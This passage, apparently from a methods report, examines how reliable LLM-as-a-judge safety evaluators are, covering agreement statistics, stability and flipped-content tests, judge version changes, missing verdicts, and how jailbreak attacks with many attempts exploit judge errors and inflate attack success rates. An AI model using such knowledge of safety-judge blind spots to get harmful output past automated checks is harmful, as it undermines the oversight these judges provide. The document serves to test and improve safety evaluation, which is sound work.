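| Refusal | 98.1% | 96.3% | 0.79 | 2 of 2 refusals |
| Cause of failure | 77.8% | 66.7% | 0.40 | 6 of 18 |

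The judge clearly beat the constant judge only on the cause of failure. It did worse than the constant judge on safety risk, where it found none of the 11 responses that Reynolds had labelled risky. The high kappa for refusals depends on two responses. If the judge had missed them, its raw agreement would still have been 94.4%, but kappa would have dropped to about zero.

Reynolds then had three judge models grade the same responses again, with and without a description of the expected behaviour in the prompt. The best judge, mistral-small:24b, reached 77.8% on task success, 11 points above the constant judge. In that run it used only two of the three labels, never "partial success", which raised its agreement because partial successes were the smaller part of the set. It found 6 of the 7 policy violations with the description and only 3 without it. Across the three judges, however, the data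 are too limited to establish that removing the description lowers agreement.

The pilot is small and partly circular. Reynolds wrote the items, the expected behaviours and the labels, so nobody has checked the labels independently. The first judge graded 18 of its own responses and was given the expected behaviour. The 54 responses come from only 18 items, and when Reynolds resampled by item, the interval for kappa on task success ran from −0.10 to 0.54. The payloads were harmless words and dummy passwords, and all the judges were small local models, so the pilot gives no estimate of how well a stronger judge would do on real safety data. It does show that readers can easily mistake a figure like 88.9% for success if the constant judge's 85.2% is not reported with it.

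### Agreement among experts as a benchmark

Experts also disagree with each other, so many studies compare the judge's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement among themselves, which is called the human-human benchmark. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* reports an example from *HealthBench*, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations. HealthBench measures agreement with macro F1, which gives common and rare labels equal weight. Pairs of doctors scored between 0.569 and 0.730, and the model paired with doctors scored between 0.572 and 0.706.

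If a judge meets this benchmark, replacing one of the experts with it would leave the panel about as consistent as before. That is useful to know, particularly when the alternative is to hire another expert. Meeting the benchmark doesn't show that the judge or the experts are right. When the experts agree poorly with each other, a judge can meet it and still be unreliable.

A judge can agree with experts more often than the experts agree with each other. Suppose each pharmacist is right on 90% of transcripts and they make their errors independently. Two of them will both be right on 81% of transcripts and both be wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82%. A perfect judge would agree with each of them on 90%. This is one possible reason GPT-4 agreed with people more often than people agreed with each other in the 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues.

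A judge that agrees with each pharmacist on 82% of transcripts could be as accurate as they are, or it could be wrong twice as often. If each pharmacist is wrong on 10% of transcripts, a judge that is wrong on 20% would still reach 82% agreement if it also made 60% of each pharmacist's mistakes.

The experts and the judge could plausibly make the same mistakes. If the pharmacists learned an outdated maximum dose and the judge's training data also contain it, they will agree on the wrong dose. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* describes a related problem between judge and target. In 27 of the 49 studies it covers, models from OpenAI's GPT family were the only judges, and a GPT judge may overlook the same medical errors that a GPT target makes. If the experts overlook them too, agreement stays high. The only way to find such errors is to check the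 labels against something outside the panel, such as the licensed dose in the official product information.

### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns the vague standard "about as good as a person" into a statistical test with a yes-or-no result. The test needs at least three human annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items that several of them have labelled.

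1. Set one annotator aside. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining annotators who agree with the judge, and the share who agree with the annotator set aside.
2. Count how often the judge's share is at least as high as the annotator's, and how often the annotator's is at least as high as the judge's. A tie counts for both.
3. Test whether the judge's rate is higher than the annotator's rate minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects how much cheaper the judge is. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
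4. Repeat this for every annotator, and correct for the fact that several tests give several chances of a false positive.
5. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

Suppose pharmacists A and B call a transcript unsafe, C calls it safe, and the judge's verdict is "unsafe". With C set aside, the judge agrees with both remaining pharmacists and C agrees with neither, so the judge wins. With A set aside, the judge and A both agree with B but not with C, so they tie.

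Calderon and colleagues applied the test to six models from 2024 on ten data sets. On nine of them, at least one combination of model and prompt style passed. Results also varied a lot within data sets. On images of skin lesions, every model that could process images passed on colour features, but they struggled with shape, such as whether a lesion was asymmetrical. On support for LGBT teenagers, all the models passed on sensitivity but failed on four of the other nine aspects.

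The allowance matters in safety work because, with ε at 0.2, a judge can pass even though its rate is well below the expert's. If unsafe items are rare, the basic test will pass a constant judge, one that always says "safe". Suppose three pharmacists label a random sample of live traffic, in which 1% of transcripts are unsafe, and agree on every item. The constant judge ties with them on the safe transcripts and loses on the unsafe ones. Its rate is 0.99 against the pharmacists' 1.00, which is within the allowance, so under the test it beats all three. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version for imbalanced labels. The medicines team should use that or run the test on a set with plenty of unsafe items, such as the validation set, where 25% of the items are unsafe and the constant judge would fail.

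*AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the idea to the common case where different people labelled different items. It repeatedly draws a panel of human labels for each item, replaces one of them with the judge's label, and checks whether the mixed panel agrees about as well as the all-human one. About 100 items are often enough. On real data, the models passed in roughly half of the set-ups. Both tests measure how closely a judge matches the group, so neither can detect a mistake the whole group makes.

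### Agreement by task and by criterion

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies. Among those that reported a comparison with people, judges often showed moderate to strong alignment with experts, but alignment differed greatly between tasks. The smaller review covered 49 studies, 13 of which involved no human evaluators. It reported agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 for structured documentation and 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning. These ranges combine different statistics from sets with different mixes of labels, so the medicines team can't use them to predict how well its own judge will agree with experts.

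Agreement can also vary widely between the criteria in one rubric. Suppose the medicines team's 100 unsafe transcripts consist of 70 with a wrong dose, 20 with a dangerous drug interaction and 10 that leave out a warning about pregnancy. The judge could catch 69, 19 and 2 of these. Its overall sensitivity would be 0.90, even though it missed eight of the ten transcripts that left out the pregnancy warning. Ten transcripts are too few to measure sensitivity on that criterion well (the 95% interval runs from 0.06 to 0.51), so the team needs enough unsafe items for every criterion it cares about.

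Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, found differences of this kind in Rwanda. Five language models and local clinicians answered clinical questions written by community health workers. Six Rwandan doctors and five judge models then scored a sample of 524 query-response pairs, which the study counts as about 3,000 responses because each question had up to six answers. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, such as agreement with medical consensus, likelihood of harm and demographic bias.

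The best judge, Claude 4.1 Opus, matched the doctors on 4 of the 11 criteria. MedGemma matched them on 3, and GPT-OSS on none. Averaged over all criteria, Claude's scores were close to the doctors', partly because the criteria where it was too lenient offset those where it was too harsh. Gemini 2.5 Pro was too lenient on 8 criteria, and GPT-5 was too harsh on 8. The best weighted panel of judges did slightly better than Claude alone, matching the doctors on 5 criteria, but Williams and colleagues chose its weights to fit the same doctors' scores, so it might do worse on new data.

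Williams and colleagues counted a judge as equivalent to the doctors if its average score on a criterion was, with 95% probability, within 0.2 points of the doctors' average. A judge can meet this standard and still score individual answers wrongly, for example by giving a 5 to an answer that deserves a 3 and a 3 to one that deserves a 5. Agreement on individual answers was much weaker than agreement on averages. The mean weighted kappa was 0.22 between a judge and a doctor, compared with 0.32 between two doctors and 0.53 between two judges. The judges also agreed strongly with their own reruns, at 0.90, so a judge can be very consistent and still disagree with the doctors.

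All the judges failed on demographic bias. Virtually all of them were in effect constant judges on this criterion, giving every answer a perfect score, while the doctors rated some answers as biased. If biased answers are rare, a judge like this can have high raw agreement with the doctors and a similar average score even though it never identifies a biased answer. An overall score across the 11 criteria would have hidden the problem.

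The doctors' scores aren't a perfect standard either. Pairs of doctors discussed any scores that differed by more than one point, and Williams and colleagues removed the few cases that stayed unresolved. The human-human kappa of 0.32 was calculated after these discussions, and independent scores would probably have agreed even less. Williams and colleagues also point out that a judge may disagree with the doctors because it is closer to the right answer. The study can't test this because the doctors' scores are its only standard.

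Reese and colleagues found a similar spread with criteria they had developed with psychologists and psychiatrists. They used a language model to turn published case descriptions of patients with delusions or hallucinations into first-person messages to a chatbot. They collected four chatbots' answers to 16 of these messages and asked seven yes-or-no questions about each answer, such as whether it fails to suggest professional help. Two people answered all 448 questions independently, with a kappa of 0.80, and then settled their disagreements. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a kappa of 0.75 against these agreed labels, and a majority vote of three judges had 0.74.

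The vote's kappa was 0.97 on whether the answer fails to suggest professional help, which is easy to see in the text, but 0.34 on whether it encourages or embellishes the delusion, which takes interpretation. A team that looked only at the overall kappa of 0.74 could easily miss that the judges are weak at recognising answers that feed a delusion. Each criterion's kappa is based on only 64 answers, so it is uncertain. The two raters had guidance from clinicians but no clinical training, so all these figures measure agreement with informed laypeople.

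The overall kappas of 0.75 and 0.80 are not quite comparable, because the judge's kappa measures its agreement with labels that two people had settled together, while the human kappa measures agreement between those people's separate answers. Both may also be too high, because combining criteria can raise kappa. Suppose the right answer is "yes" for 90 of 100 items on one criterion and for 10 of 100 on another. A judge that always answers "yes" on the first and "no" on the second has a kappa of 0 on each. Across all 200 answers, however, it is right 90% of the time, against 50% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.80.

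## Testing whether verdicts are stable

In a single run, the medicines team measured a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 for its judge. Those figures are of little use if a second run, or an extra blank line in a transcript, would have changed the verdicts. A stability test changes one thing irrelevant to safety and counts how many verdicts change. The team also needs the opposite test, making a safe answer unsafe and checking that the verdict changes.

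### Six tests

| Test | What the team changes | What it counts | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat runs | Nothing; the judge grades the same item three to five times | Items with different verdicts between runs | Some verdicts are partly random |
| Swapped order | Which of two answers comes first | Pairs where a different answer wins | Position decides some contests |
| Paraphrase and formatting | Wording, blank lines, spacing, indentation | Items whose verdict changes | A target's style affects its score |
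| Length | Padding or trimming, with the same facts | Items whose verdict changes, and in which direction | Longer or shorter answers have an unearned advantage |
| Rubric wording | The judge's prompt, with the same definition of "unsafe" | Items whose verdict changes, and the share flagged | The unsafe rate depends on how someone happened to phrase the prompt |
| Flipped content | A fact that makes a safe answer unsafe, or the reverse | Items whose verdict stays the same | The judge doesn't respond to the thing it should measure |

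Repeat runs measure stability only when response caching is off. With caching on, the system returns the stored reply from the first run, and any judge looks perfectly stable. The swapped-order test applies only to judges that compare two answers, so the medicines judge, which grades one transcript at a time, doesn't need it.

Zhang's experiment with twelve versions of a judge prompt is an example of the rubric-wording test. The medicines team should run this test on the items it used to write the prompt, not on the reserved validation set.

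A pharmacist also has to check the edited transcripts, because if a paraphrase drops a warning, the correct verdict changes and the judge's verdict should change too.

### A worked procedure

Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, present an open-source tool from the research organisation RAND that automates most of these tests, though not swapped order or rubric wording. It works in four steps:

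1. The harness loads a sample of items and converts them to a common format.
2. A language model writes altered versions, and a second model checks that each alteration had the intended effect. A person can then accept, edit or reject each version.
3. The judge grades the altered items.
4. The harness calculates how often the judge's verdict matches the expected label.

Dev and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as judges. Their benchmarks included FORTRESS (misuse that threatens national security), HarmBench (harmful content) and PERSUADE (school essays scored from 1 to 6). The table shows the four judges' average agreement with the expected label.

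| Test | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat runs | 83.3% | 68.2% | 37.5% |
| Formatting (three kinds) | 72.5% to 82.5% | 50.0% to 61.7% | 35.0% to 52.5% |
| Paraphrase | 57.5% | 71.7% | 60.0% |
| Longer version | 65.0% | 76.7% | 42.5% |
| Shorter version | 72.5% | not reported | 47.5% |
| Flipped content | 50.0% | 63.3% | not run |

Dev and colleagues conclude that no judge was reliable on every benchmark, and that formatting changes hurt the judges' performance more than paraphrasing did. The second conclusion is doubtful because the tests compare a judge's scores with the expected ones, so a judge that gives an essay the same wrong score every time fails the repeat test despite being perfectly stable. On PERSUADE, the judges matched only 37.5% of expected scores when nothing had changed, so the 35.0% to 52.5% they matched after reformatting is little evidence about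 the effect of formatting. On FORTRESS, the judges did better after reformatting than after paraphrasing. Each test also used only about ten items, so one verdict can move a judge's score by up to ten points. A team that uses the harness should save the judge's verdicts on the original items and count changes from those.

The flipped-content result on FORTRESS is more worrying. After a rewrite meant to reverse the correct label, the judges gave the new label half the time, no better than chance. The rewriting model, GPT-4o mini, may have failed to reverse some labels, though human reviewers found no need to edit the rewrites.

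The fourth benchmark, AgentHarm, consists of transcripts in which an AI agent carries out a harmful task in several steps. Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet 4.5 for this benchmark, detected 11 of the 16 violations that the harness had inserted, and the other judges detected 14 each. The 95% intervals (44% to 86% and 64% to 97%) overlap widely, so the difference could be due to chance. Reviewers had to modify 14 of the 16 transcripts with inserted violations, mainly because of safety guardrails in the model that edited them. A safety team will therefore probably have to write many of its unsafe versions by hand.

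### Twenty-one judges, three benchmarks

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports a much larger study, with 21 judges from nine providers and about 541,000 judgments. The study used three sets of paired answers. MT-Bench, from the 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, supplied 2,391 comparisons with human preference votes. JudgeBench has 350 items with an objectively correct answer, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a better and a worse answer.

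All judges ran at temperature 0, with built-in reasoning switched off or limited, and went through up to three protocols:

- **Agreement:** one verdict per item, compared with the human or correct label, on all three benchmarks.
- **Consistency:** three to five fresh runs per item in both orders, with caching off, for 17 judges on MT-Bench and JudgeBench.
- **Bias audit:** both orders, together with the lengths of the answers, for all 21 judges on MT-Bench.

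Results differed greatly between benchmarks. Kappas ranged from 0.376 to 0.511 on MT-Bench and from 0.271 to 0.875 on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, so a judge that predicts people's preferences well may still be poor at recognising correct answers.

Even at temperature 0, the judges changed some verdicts between runs. Test-retest reliability, measured as Krippendorff's alpha between a judge's own runs, averaged 0.944 on MT-Bench and 0.913 on JudgeBench. Swapping the order of the answers changed 9.9% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17.3% on JudgeBench.

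RewardBench's standard loader for judges that write out their verdicts puts the better answer first in every pair. A judge that always picks the first answer would score 100%, and kappa is zero for every judge because the correct label never varies. Norman and colleagues avoided this by randomising the order. A team that builds its own pairs should do the same.

### Why a stable judge can be wrong every time

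Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability on MT-Bench, 0.992, and also the largest position bias, 0.192. Norman and colleagues define position bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of contests won by the answer shown first. Each answer appears once in each position, so the first position should win half of the contests if order has no effect on the verdicts and there are no ties.

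The 0.192 is hard to reconcile with another figure in the study. If the first answer won 69.2% of contests, swapping the order would have to change at least 38.4% of verdicts, but the study reports 18.9% for Qwen on MT-Bench. Ties could explain the difference. If the judge often called a tie, the first answer would win fewer than half of the contests even if the judge had no preference for either position, and 0.192 would overstate the bias.

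The JudgeBench results avoid this problem. Swapping the order of the answers changed 36.7% of Qwen's verdicts, although its test-retest reliability was 0.979. Only one answer in each pair is correct, so when the two verdicts differ, at least one must be wrong.

Running a judge repeatedly on the same items reveals its random errors but not its systematic ones. A judge that always picks the first of two answers has perfect test-retest reliability, yet it is wrong half the time if the correct answer is equally often first and second. A judge that grades answers about medicines and has learned an outdated maximum dose will pass the same dangerous answer in every run.

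Taking a majority vote over repeated runs doesn't help much, because the runs share most of their errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested this with the small model Qwen3-1.7B on LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading response pairs. Accuracy was 46.3% with one vote and 48.2% with five.

Whether a judge appears to have a length bias can depend on the test. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, below 0.011 for all 21 judges, and recommend giving this bias less attention. But long and short answers also differ in quality, which can hide an effect of length. Yang and colleagues instead added harmless padding to answers and measured a verbosity bias of 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the stronger MiniMax models. The two studies used different judges, but padding is the better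 test because it changes only the length.

### The gap between raw agreement and kappa

Norman and colleagues also report that raw agreement on MT-Bench was 33 to 41 points higher than kappa for every judge. They attribute the gap to chance agreement and give the example of a judge with 85% agreement and a kappa of about 0.48. These numbers don't fit together. MT-Bench has three labels (first answer, second answer, tie), and the paper puts chance agreement at about one third. Kappa would then be

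(0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.78.

A kappa of 0.48 corresponds to an agreement of about 65%. The reported agreement is higher, probably because it leaves out comparisons that people called ties, while kappa appears to include them. Counting ties caused a similar drop in the 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues. If so, about 20 of the 37 points between the reported agreement and kappa come from comparing different sets of items, and only about 17 come from correcting for chance.

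The paper's explanation for the size of the gap is also backwards, because balanced labels lower chance agreement rather than raising it. On RewardBench, which has no ties, the average gap is about 10 points, and the kappas roughly match what the formula gives when chance agreement is one half. The advice to report kappa is still good, but readers shouldn't take a gap of 33 to 41 points as the usual effect of chance agreement.

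From these results Norman and colleagues derive a minimum validation in five steps:

1. Report kappa or alpha next to raw agreement, and treat it as the main figure.
2. Show each pair in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Measure test-retest reliability over at least three runs at temperature 0, with caching off.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
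5. If test-retest reliability is above 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

These steps suit judges that compare answers. They would not be enough for the medicines judge, because they include no flipped-content test and public benchmarks can't measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity on the team's own transcripts.

### Changes that should alter the verdict

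A judge that calls every transcript safe passes every stability test. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures both how often each judge's verdict stays the same when it should and how often it changes when it should.

The judges had to decide whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. Chen and colleagues made small edits to these claims. Some edits widened the claim, such as from one river basin to all basins, and others made it sound more certain, such as by deleting "may". Control edits changed only the format, register or order of clauses. Three people then read 478 pairs without knowing which sentence had been edited, and an edit counted only if the majority agreed that it had the intended effect.

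Seven judges graded the claims on a scale. The researchers set each judge's cutoff for a changed verdict so that at least 90% of the control edits left the verdict unchanged. On average, the verdict stayed the same for 94.5% of control edits and changed for only 31.9% of the edits that altered the claim. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, detected 56.1% of the edits that altered the claim. All seven were better at detecting edits that widened a claim (38.3% on average) than edits that made it more certain (26.2%). Deleted hedges were the hardest to detect, at 21.0%.

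The rates depend on the cutoffs, since a looser cutoff would flag more real changes and more harmless ones. The study also covers only one kind of judgment, so its 31.9% isn't an estimate for medicines. The abstract also mentions a result about what happens when a model is told to be accurate. The body of the paper lists that experiment as not yet run, but the main finding doesn't depend on it.

The medicines team can run the same kind of test. It takes 50 safe answers that the judge passes and raises the dose in each above the licensed maximum. In another 50, it deletes a condition such as "only if you have no kidney disease". Pharmacists confirm that the edited answers are unsafe, and the judge grades them. If the judge flags 45 of the dose edits but only 12 of the deleted conditions, it often misses deleted conditions, a weakness that a good overall sensitivity could hide. These rates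 don't estimate sensitivity on live traffic, because real unsafe answers may be easier or harder to spot than edited ones.

### Stable verdicts with unstable reasons

A verdict can also stay the same while the judge's explanation changes. Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, had four judges check whether texts written for human resources departments followed their instructions. Each judge graded 320 texts in 90 runs at temperature 0 and gave a reason with every verdict. The verdicts agreed between runs more than 99% of the time.

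The reasons varied far more. Shergadwala extracted the number, quotation or assertion each reason relied on, grouped the matching ones, and calculated the share of runs in the largest group. This share was 96% when the judges checked whether a text had at least two project examples, but only 19% when they checked whether it stayed within 200 words. A judge might count 185 words in one run and 192 in the next, and answer "yes" both times.

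The verdict is still right if the text has 185 words. If it has 205, a judge that can't count may pass it, and the written reason would look convincing to an auditor. Shergadwala measured only agreement between runs, so we don't know how many verdicts were wrong. The judges were also older models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, and current ones may count better. Unstable reasons matter less for judgments of tone or style, because two different quotations can support the same verdict equally well.

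Shergadwala recommends using code to check everything it can, such as word counts, file formats and exact matches, so that the language model judges only what needs reading. In the medicines judge, the model could extract the drug and the dose, and a few lines of code could compare the dose with the licensed maximum. The comparison would then be the same in every run, and the team could test the extraction separately.

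### A new version is a new judge

When a provider updates the model behind a judge, the judge's scores can change even though the target's answers are the same. Yang and colleagues tested this by grading fixed answers from four data sets with eight judges: four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax. Of 18 comparisons between neighbouring versions, only two showed a reliable improvement, both from the smallest Qwen3 to the next size up. None of the MiniMax updates made a reliable difference to accuracy. The largest Qwen3 has about 19 times as many parameters as the smallest, but was slightly less accurate on two of the four data sets. A team therefore can't assume that a newer or larger model will be a better judge of its own items.

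Switching judges can change the results much more. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) graded the same answers to harmful questions with three small safety classifiers. LlamaGuard flagged 14.1% as unsafe, ShieldGemma 16.9% and WildGuard 19.6%. For questions about fraud, WildGuard flagged 16.2% and ShieldGemma 0.2%. ShieldGemma checks for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual content, none of which clearly covers fraud. A company that switched from WildGuard to ShieldGemma would report almost no unsafe answers about fraud, even if its chatbot had not changed.

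The medicines team should therefore rerun its labelled validation set after every change to the model, prompt, settings or parser. Suppose the old version caught 90 of the 100 unsafe transcripts and the new one catches 82. The 95% intervals overlap (83% to 94% and 73% to 88%), but because both versions graded the same transcripts, the team can compare their verdicts on each one. If the new version misses ten that the old one caught and catches two that the old one missed, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven only about 4% of the time. This calculation is McNemar's test, which Yang and colleagues also used.

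The team would probably not notice this change in live traffic. With 1,000 unsafe transcripts among 100,000, misses would rise from 100 to 180, but total flags would fall only from 5,850 to 5,770, which would look like a slight improvement in the assistant's safety.

Two versions of a judge can be equally accurate and still give different verdicts. Each could catch 90 of the 100 unsafe transcripts but miss a different ten, so the team needs to save the verdict on every item as well as the totals. To continue a trend across the change of version, the team should regrade some of its stored transcripts with the new one. If the new version does worse and the team rewrites the prompt in response, the team will need fresh labelled items for the final test.

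A monthly or so rerun is also sensible even when nothing seems to have changed, because providers sometimes update hosted models without notice. Norman and colleagues describe their results as a snapshot of five weeks in March and April 2026.

### Missing verdicts

When a judge returns no usable verdict, many programs insert a default value, which hides the failure. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues had two judges debate which answer was better. If the program couldn't read a reply in the first round, it recorded a win for answer A, and in later rounds it kept the previous verdict. Weak judges that debated with stronger ones gained up to 31.7 points in accuracy between the first verdict and the last. But the program didn't save the raw replies or the parsing failures, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the debate and how much from unreadable replies in the first round.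 Yang and colleagues therefore treat the result as only suggestive.

Suppose the medicines judge returns no verdict for 5% of the 100,000 live transcripts. If safe and unsafe transcripts are equally likely to lack a verdict, about 50 of the 1,000 unsafe transcripts will have none. Counting missing verdicts as "safe" lowers sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.855. Counting them as "unsafe" raises the number of flags from 5,850 to about 10,560.

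Missing verdicts are rarely spread so evenly. If the model refuses to grade the most dangerous transcripts, 300 of the 1,000 unsafe ones might have no verdict. A program that counts these as safe would catch only 630 of the 1,000, while a confusion table that leaves them out would still show a sensitivity of 0.90. Missing verdicts can also fall mostly on safe responses, as in the MUSE sample, where all the filtered responses were refusals.

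Defaults can also change how a panel of judges votes. Indira Saravanan and Fraser label a response unsafe if at least two of their three classifiers flag it. If one member of such a panel returns nothing and the program reads that as "safe", both of the others have to flag the response. If each judge catches 80% of unsafe responses and their errors are independent, the panel catches about 90% of unsafe responses when all three return verdicts, but 64% when one verdict is missing.

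The team should record "no verdict" as a separate label, retry the judge a fixed number of times, and send any transcripts that still lack a verdict to a pharmacist. Until the pharmacist has read them, the team can report the unsafe rate twice, once counting the missing verdicts as safe and once counting them as unsafe.

A reply that the parser can read may still contain the wrong verdict. In early tests on AgentHarm, Dev and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's written reasoning often contradicted the score it returned, so they used Claude Opus 4.5 there instead. Someone on the team should read a sample of complete replies, because such contradictions are not visible in the extracted labels alone.

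## Testing the judge under the conditions in which it will be used

The forecasts for the medicines judge on live traffic assume that its error rates stay the same, but those rates may change if the transcripts do. Suppose most of the unsafe answers in the validation set give a dose that is plainly too high, and then a new drug comes onto the market that was absent from the training data of the judge's model. The judge will probably miss more unsafe answers, and the old confusion table can't show it. Distribution shift is the usual name for a difference like this between the items a team validated the judge on and the items it uses the judge on.

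### Borrowed validation

Checking for a shift requires new labels, but some researchers instead cite an agreement figure from an earlier study. Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) do this in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, which presents a method for training models to resist jailbreaks. They use GPT-4o as the safety judge and justify the choice with a figure from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of harmful requests. They give GPT-4o's agreement with people as "over 80%" in one paragraph and "close to 80%" in the next.

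This is a closer match than many, because they also tested their models on SORRY-Bench's requests. But they wrote their own judge prompt, and their targets were models they had trained to write out their reasoning. The borrowed figure of 80% agreement also fits badly with their results. For one trained model, Llama-3.1-8B, the judge flagged an average of 0.81% of responses. If the judge disagreed with people on 20% of responses, false alarms could account for at most 0.81 percentage points of that, so at least 19% of the responses would be harmful ones it had missed. Either agreement was far higher than 80% here or the model is far less safe than reported, and the citation isn't enough to determine which.

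Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dialectics of Alignment*, borrow figures too, including a kappa of about 0.80, but they add a check of their own. Three of them labelled 152 responses, half of which GPT-4o had marked safe and half unsafe. On average they rejected 1.8% of the "safe" verdicts and 11.8% of the "unsafe" ones. (The paper gives 11.33% for the second figure, but its counts are 7, 5 and 15 out of 76.)

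Those labels are better evidence than the citations, but the paper pools them across targets, and its main claim compares targets. GPT-4o rated 17.4% of the responses from the base model, Mistral-7B, as safe, and 90.8% of those from the best trained version. With the same prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 rated 36.4% and 95.3% as safe. Both judges put the trained model far ahead, so the direction of the result looks solid, but the improvement is 73 points according to GPT-4o and 59 according to Claude.

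Hashemzadeh and colleagues also report that a Claude Opus judge agreed with GPT-4o on 91.9% of a sample of Mistral-7B's responses. If the two judges agreed that often on another sample in the paper, the shares they call safe could differ by at most 8.1 points. They differ by 19, so the 91.9% agreement rate doesn't hold across samples even within the same paper.

A validation figure from another study is a reason to try a judge, since it shows that a similar model once did a similar job. It does not give the judge's error rates for the prompt, targets and attacks in the new evaluation.

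### Four judges on responses to attacks

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked safety judges against human labels on the kind of data that safety papers use them to judge. The researchers expected the judges to have trouble because attacks can distort a target's responses, each target has its own style, and some kinds of harm, such as subtle propaganda, are harder to recognise than others.

They drew 100 harmful requests at random from HarmBench and ran several attacks on four open-weight targets: Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, a 27B Gemma model and Qwen-3-32B. Some attacks repeat or reword a request, and others search automatically for text to add to it. Some also use a judge's verdicts to choose between attempts.

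A judge from StrongREJECT, another jailbreak benchmark, then scored every response, and people labelled only the ones it flagged as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 and contractors labelled 4,272. The scale ran from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 and above counting as harmful.

Four other judges (Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3) graded a subset of 2,746 labelled responses. Half of these were harmful, so a judge that always gave the same verdict would score 50%. The four judges averaged 57% according to the text and 53% according to a figure caption.

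Moving the decision threshold did not help much. The area under the ROC curve summarizes a judge's performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen harmful response higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For JailJudge on Llama-3.1-8B's responses, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack.

False flags also distorted the comparison between attacks. One attack, which makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, had the highest success rate in the paper's lead example. It had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision.

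### How much the near-chance result shows

The paper gives the total as 6,642 labels in most places but 6,442 in one, and it counts four attacks in one sentence but five in others. It also lists 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the set and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. The counts must be right and the percentages swapped, because the paper also reports that the number of responses falls from level 1 to level 5, so the harmful levels, 3 to 5, can't hold more than 60% of them.

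People judged only about 22% of the flagged responses harmful. That figure depends on how many responses came from each attack, but it is low for a judge that researchers use to count successful attacks. The labellers were told to count an attempt to comply as harmful even if the instructions in the response wouldn't work, so useless instructions don't explain the low figure.

The near-chance accuracy of the other four judges is easier to misread. Under the same procedure, a team testing the medicines judge, which flags 900 unsafe live transcripts and 4,950 safe ones, would keep only flagged transcripts and balance them, 900 of each. The medicines judge would score exactly 50% on this set because it flagged everything in it. A second judge with the same error rates would score 92.5% if its errors were independent of the first judge's, and 50% if it made the same errors.

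Near-chance accuracy on such a set therefore suggests that the four judges share many of the StrongREJECT judge's errors. It doesn't mean that they get half of all responses wrong, since the filter removed the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The error rates that Maple and colleagues measured for the MLCommons ensemble on responses to jailbreaks would give about 73% accuracy on a balanced set, which is poor but well above chance.

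The study also can't show how much harm judges miss, because nobody labelled the responses that the StrongREJECT judge had passed. Most were refusals, and labelling them would have used up the budget. This gap matters a great deal for a team that wants to know whether its judge catches unsafe answers, but less for attack success rates, where a single flagged response counts as a success and precision is the main concern.

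All four judges are specialised safety models, and the HarmBench classifier runs on Llama 2, a model from 2023. A general-purpose frontier model of 2026 might do much better. Hashemzadeh and colleagues confirmed about 88% of GPT-4o's "unsafe" verdicts, but they tested mostly without attacks and included very unsafe models in their sample, both of which raise precision. The percentages in *A Coin Flip for Safety* are a good reason to test a current judge under attack, but they are a poor predictor of how it will perform.

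### Selection against the judge

An attack that makes many attempts gives the judge many chances to be wrong. Suppose a target never gives a harmful response, the judge wrongly flags 5% of its responses, and an attack counts as successful if the judge flags any attempt. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in n attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

| Attempts per request | Apparent success rate |
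|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

The true success rate is zero in every row. With 10,000 attempts, a false-flag rate of 0.01% would produce an apparent success rate of 63%.

A judge's errors are rarely independent across attempts. If they depended entirely on the request, the judge might wrongly flag every response to 5% of the requests and never flag the rest, and the apparent success rate would stay at 5% however many attempts the attack made. Errors usually depend partly on the request, and finding out how much requires labeling the flagged responses.

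*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses per request before calling an attack successful. At a precision of 22%, meaning that 22% of flagged responses are genuine, a set of ten contains at least one genuine response 92% of the time if the judge's errors are independent. But if something about the request misleads the judge, all ten may be false positives. Having a person read the flagged responses is slower but establishes whether any are genuine.

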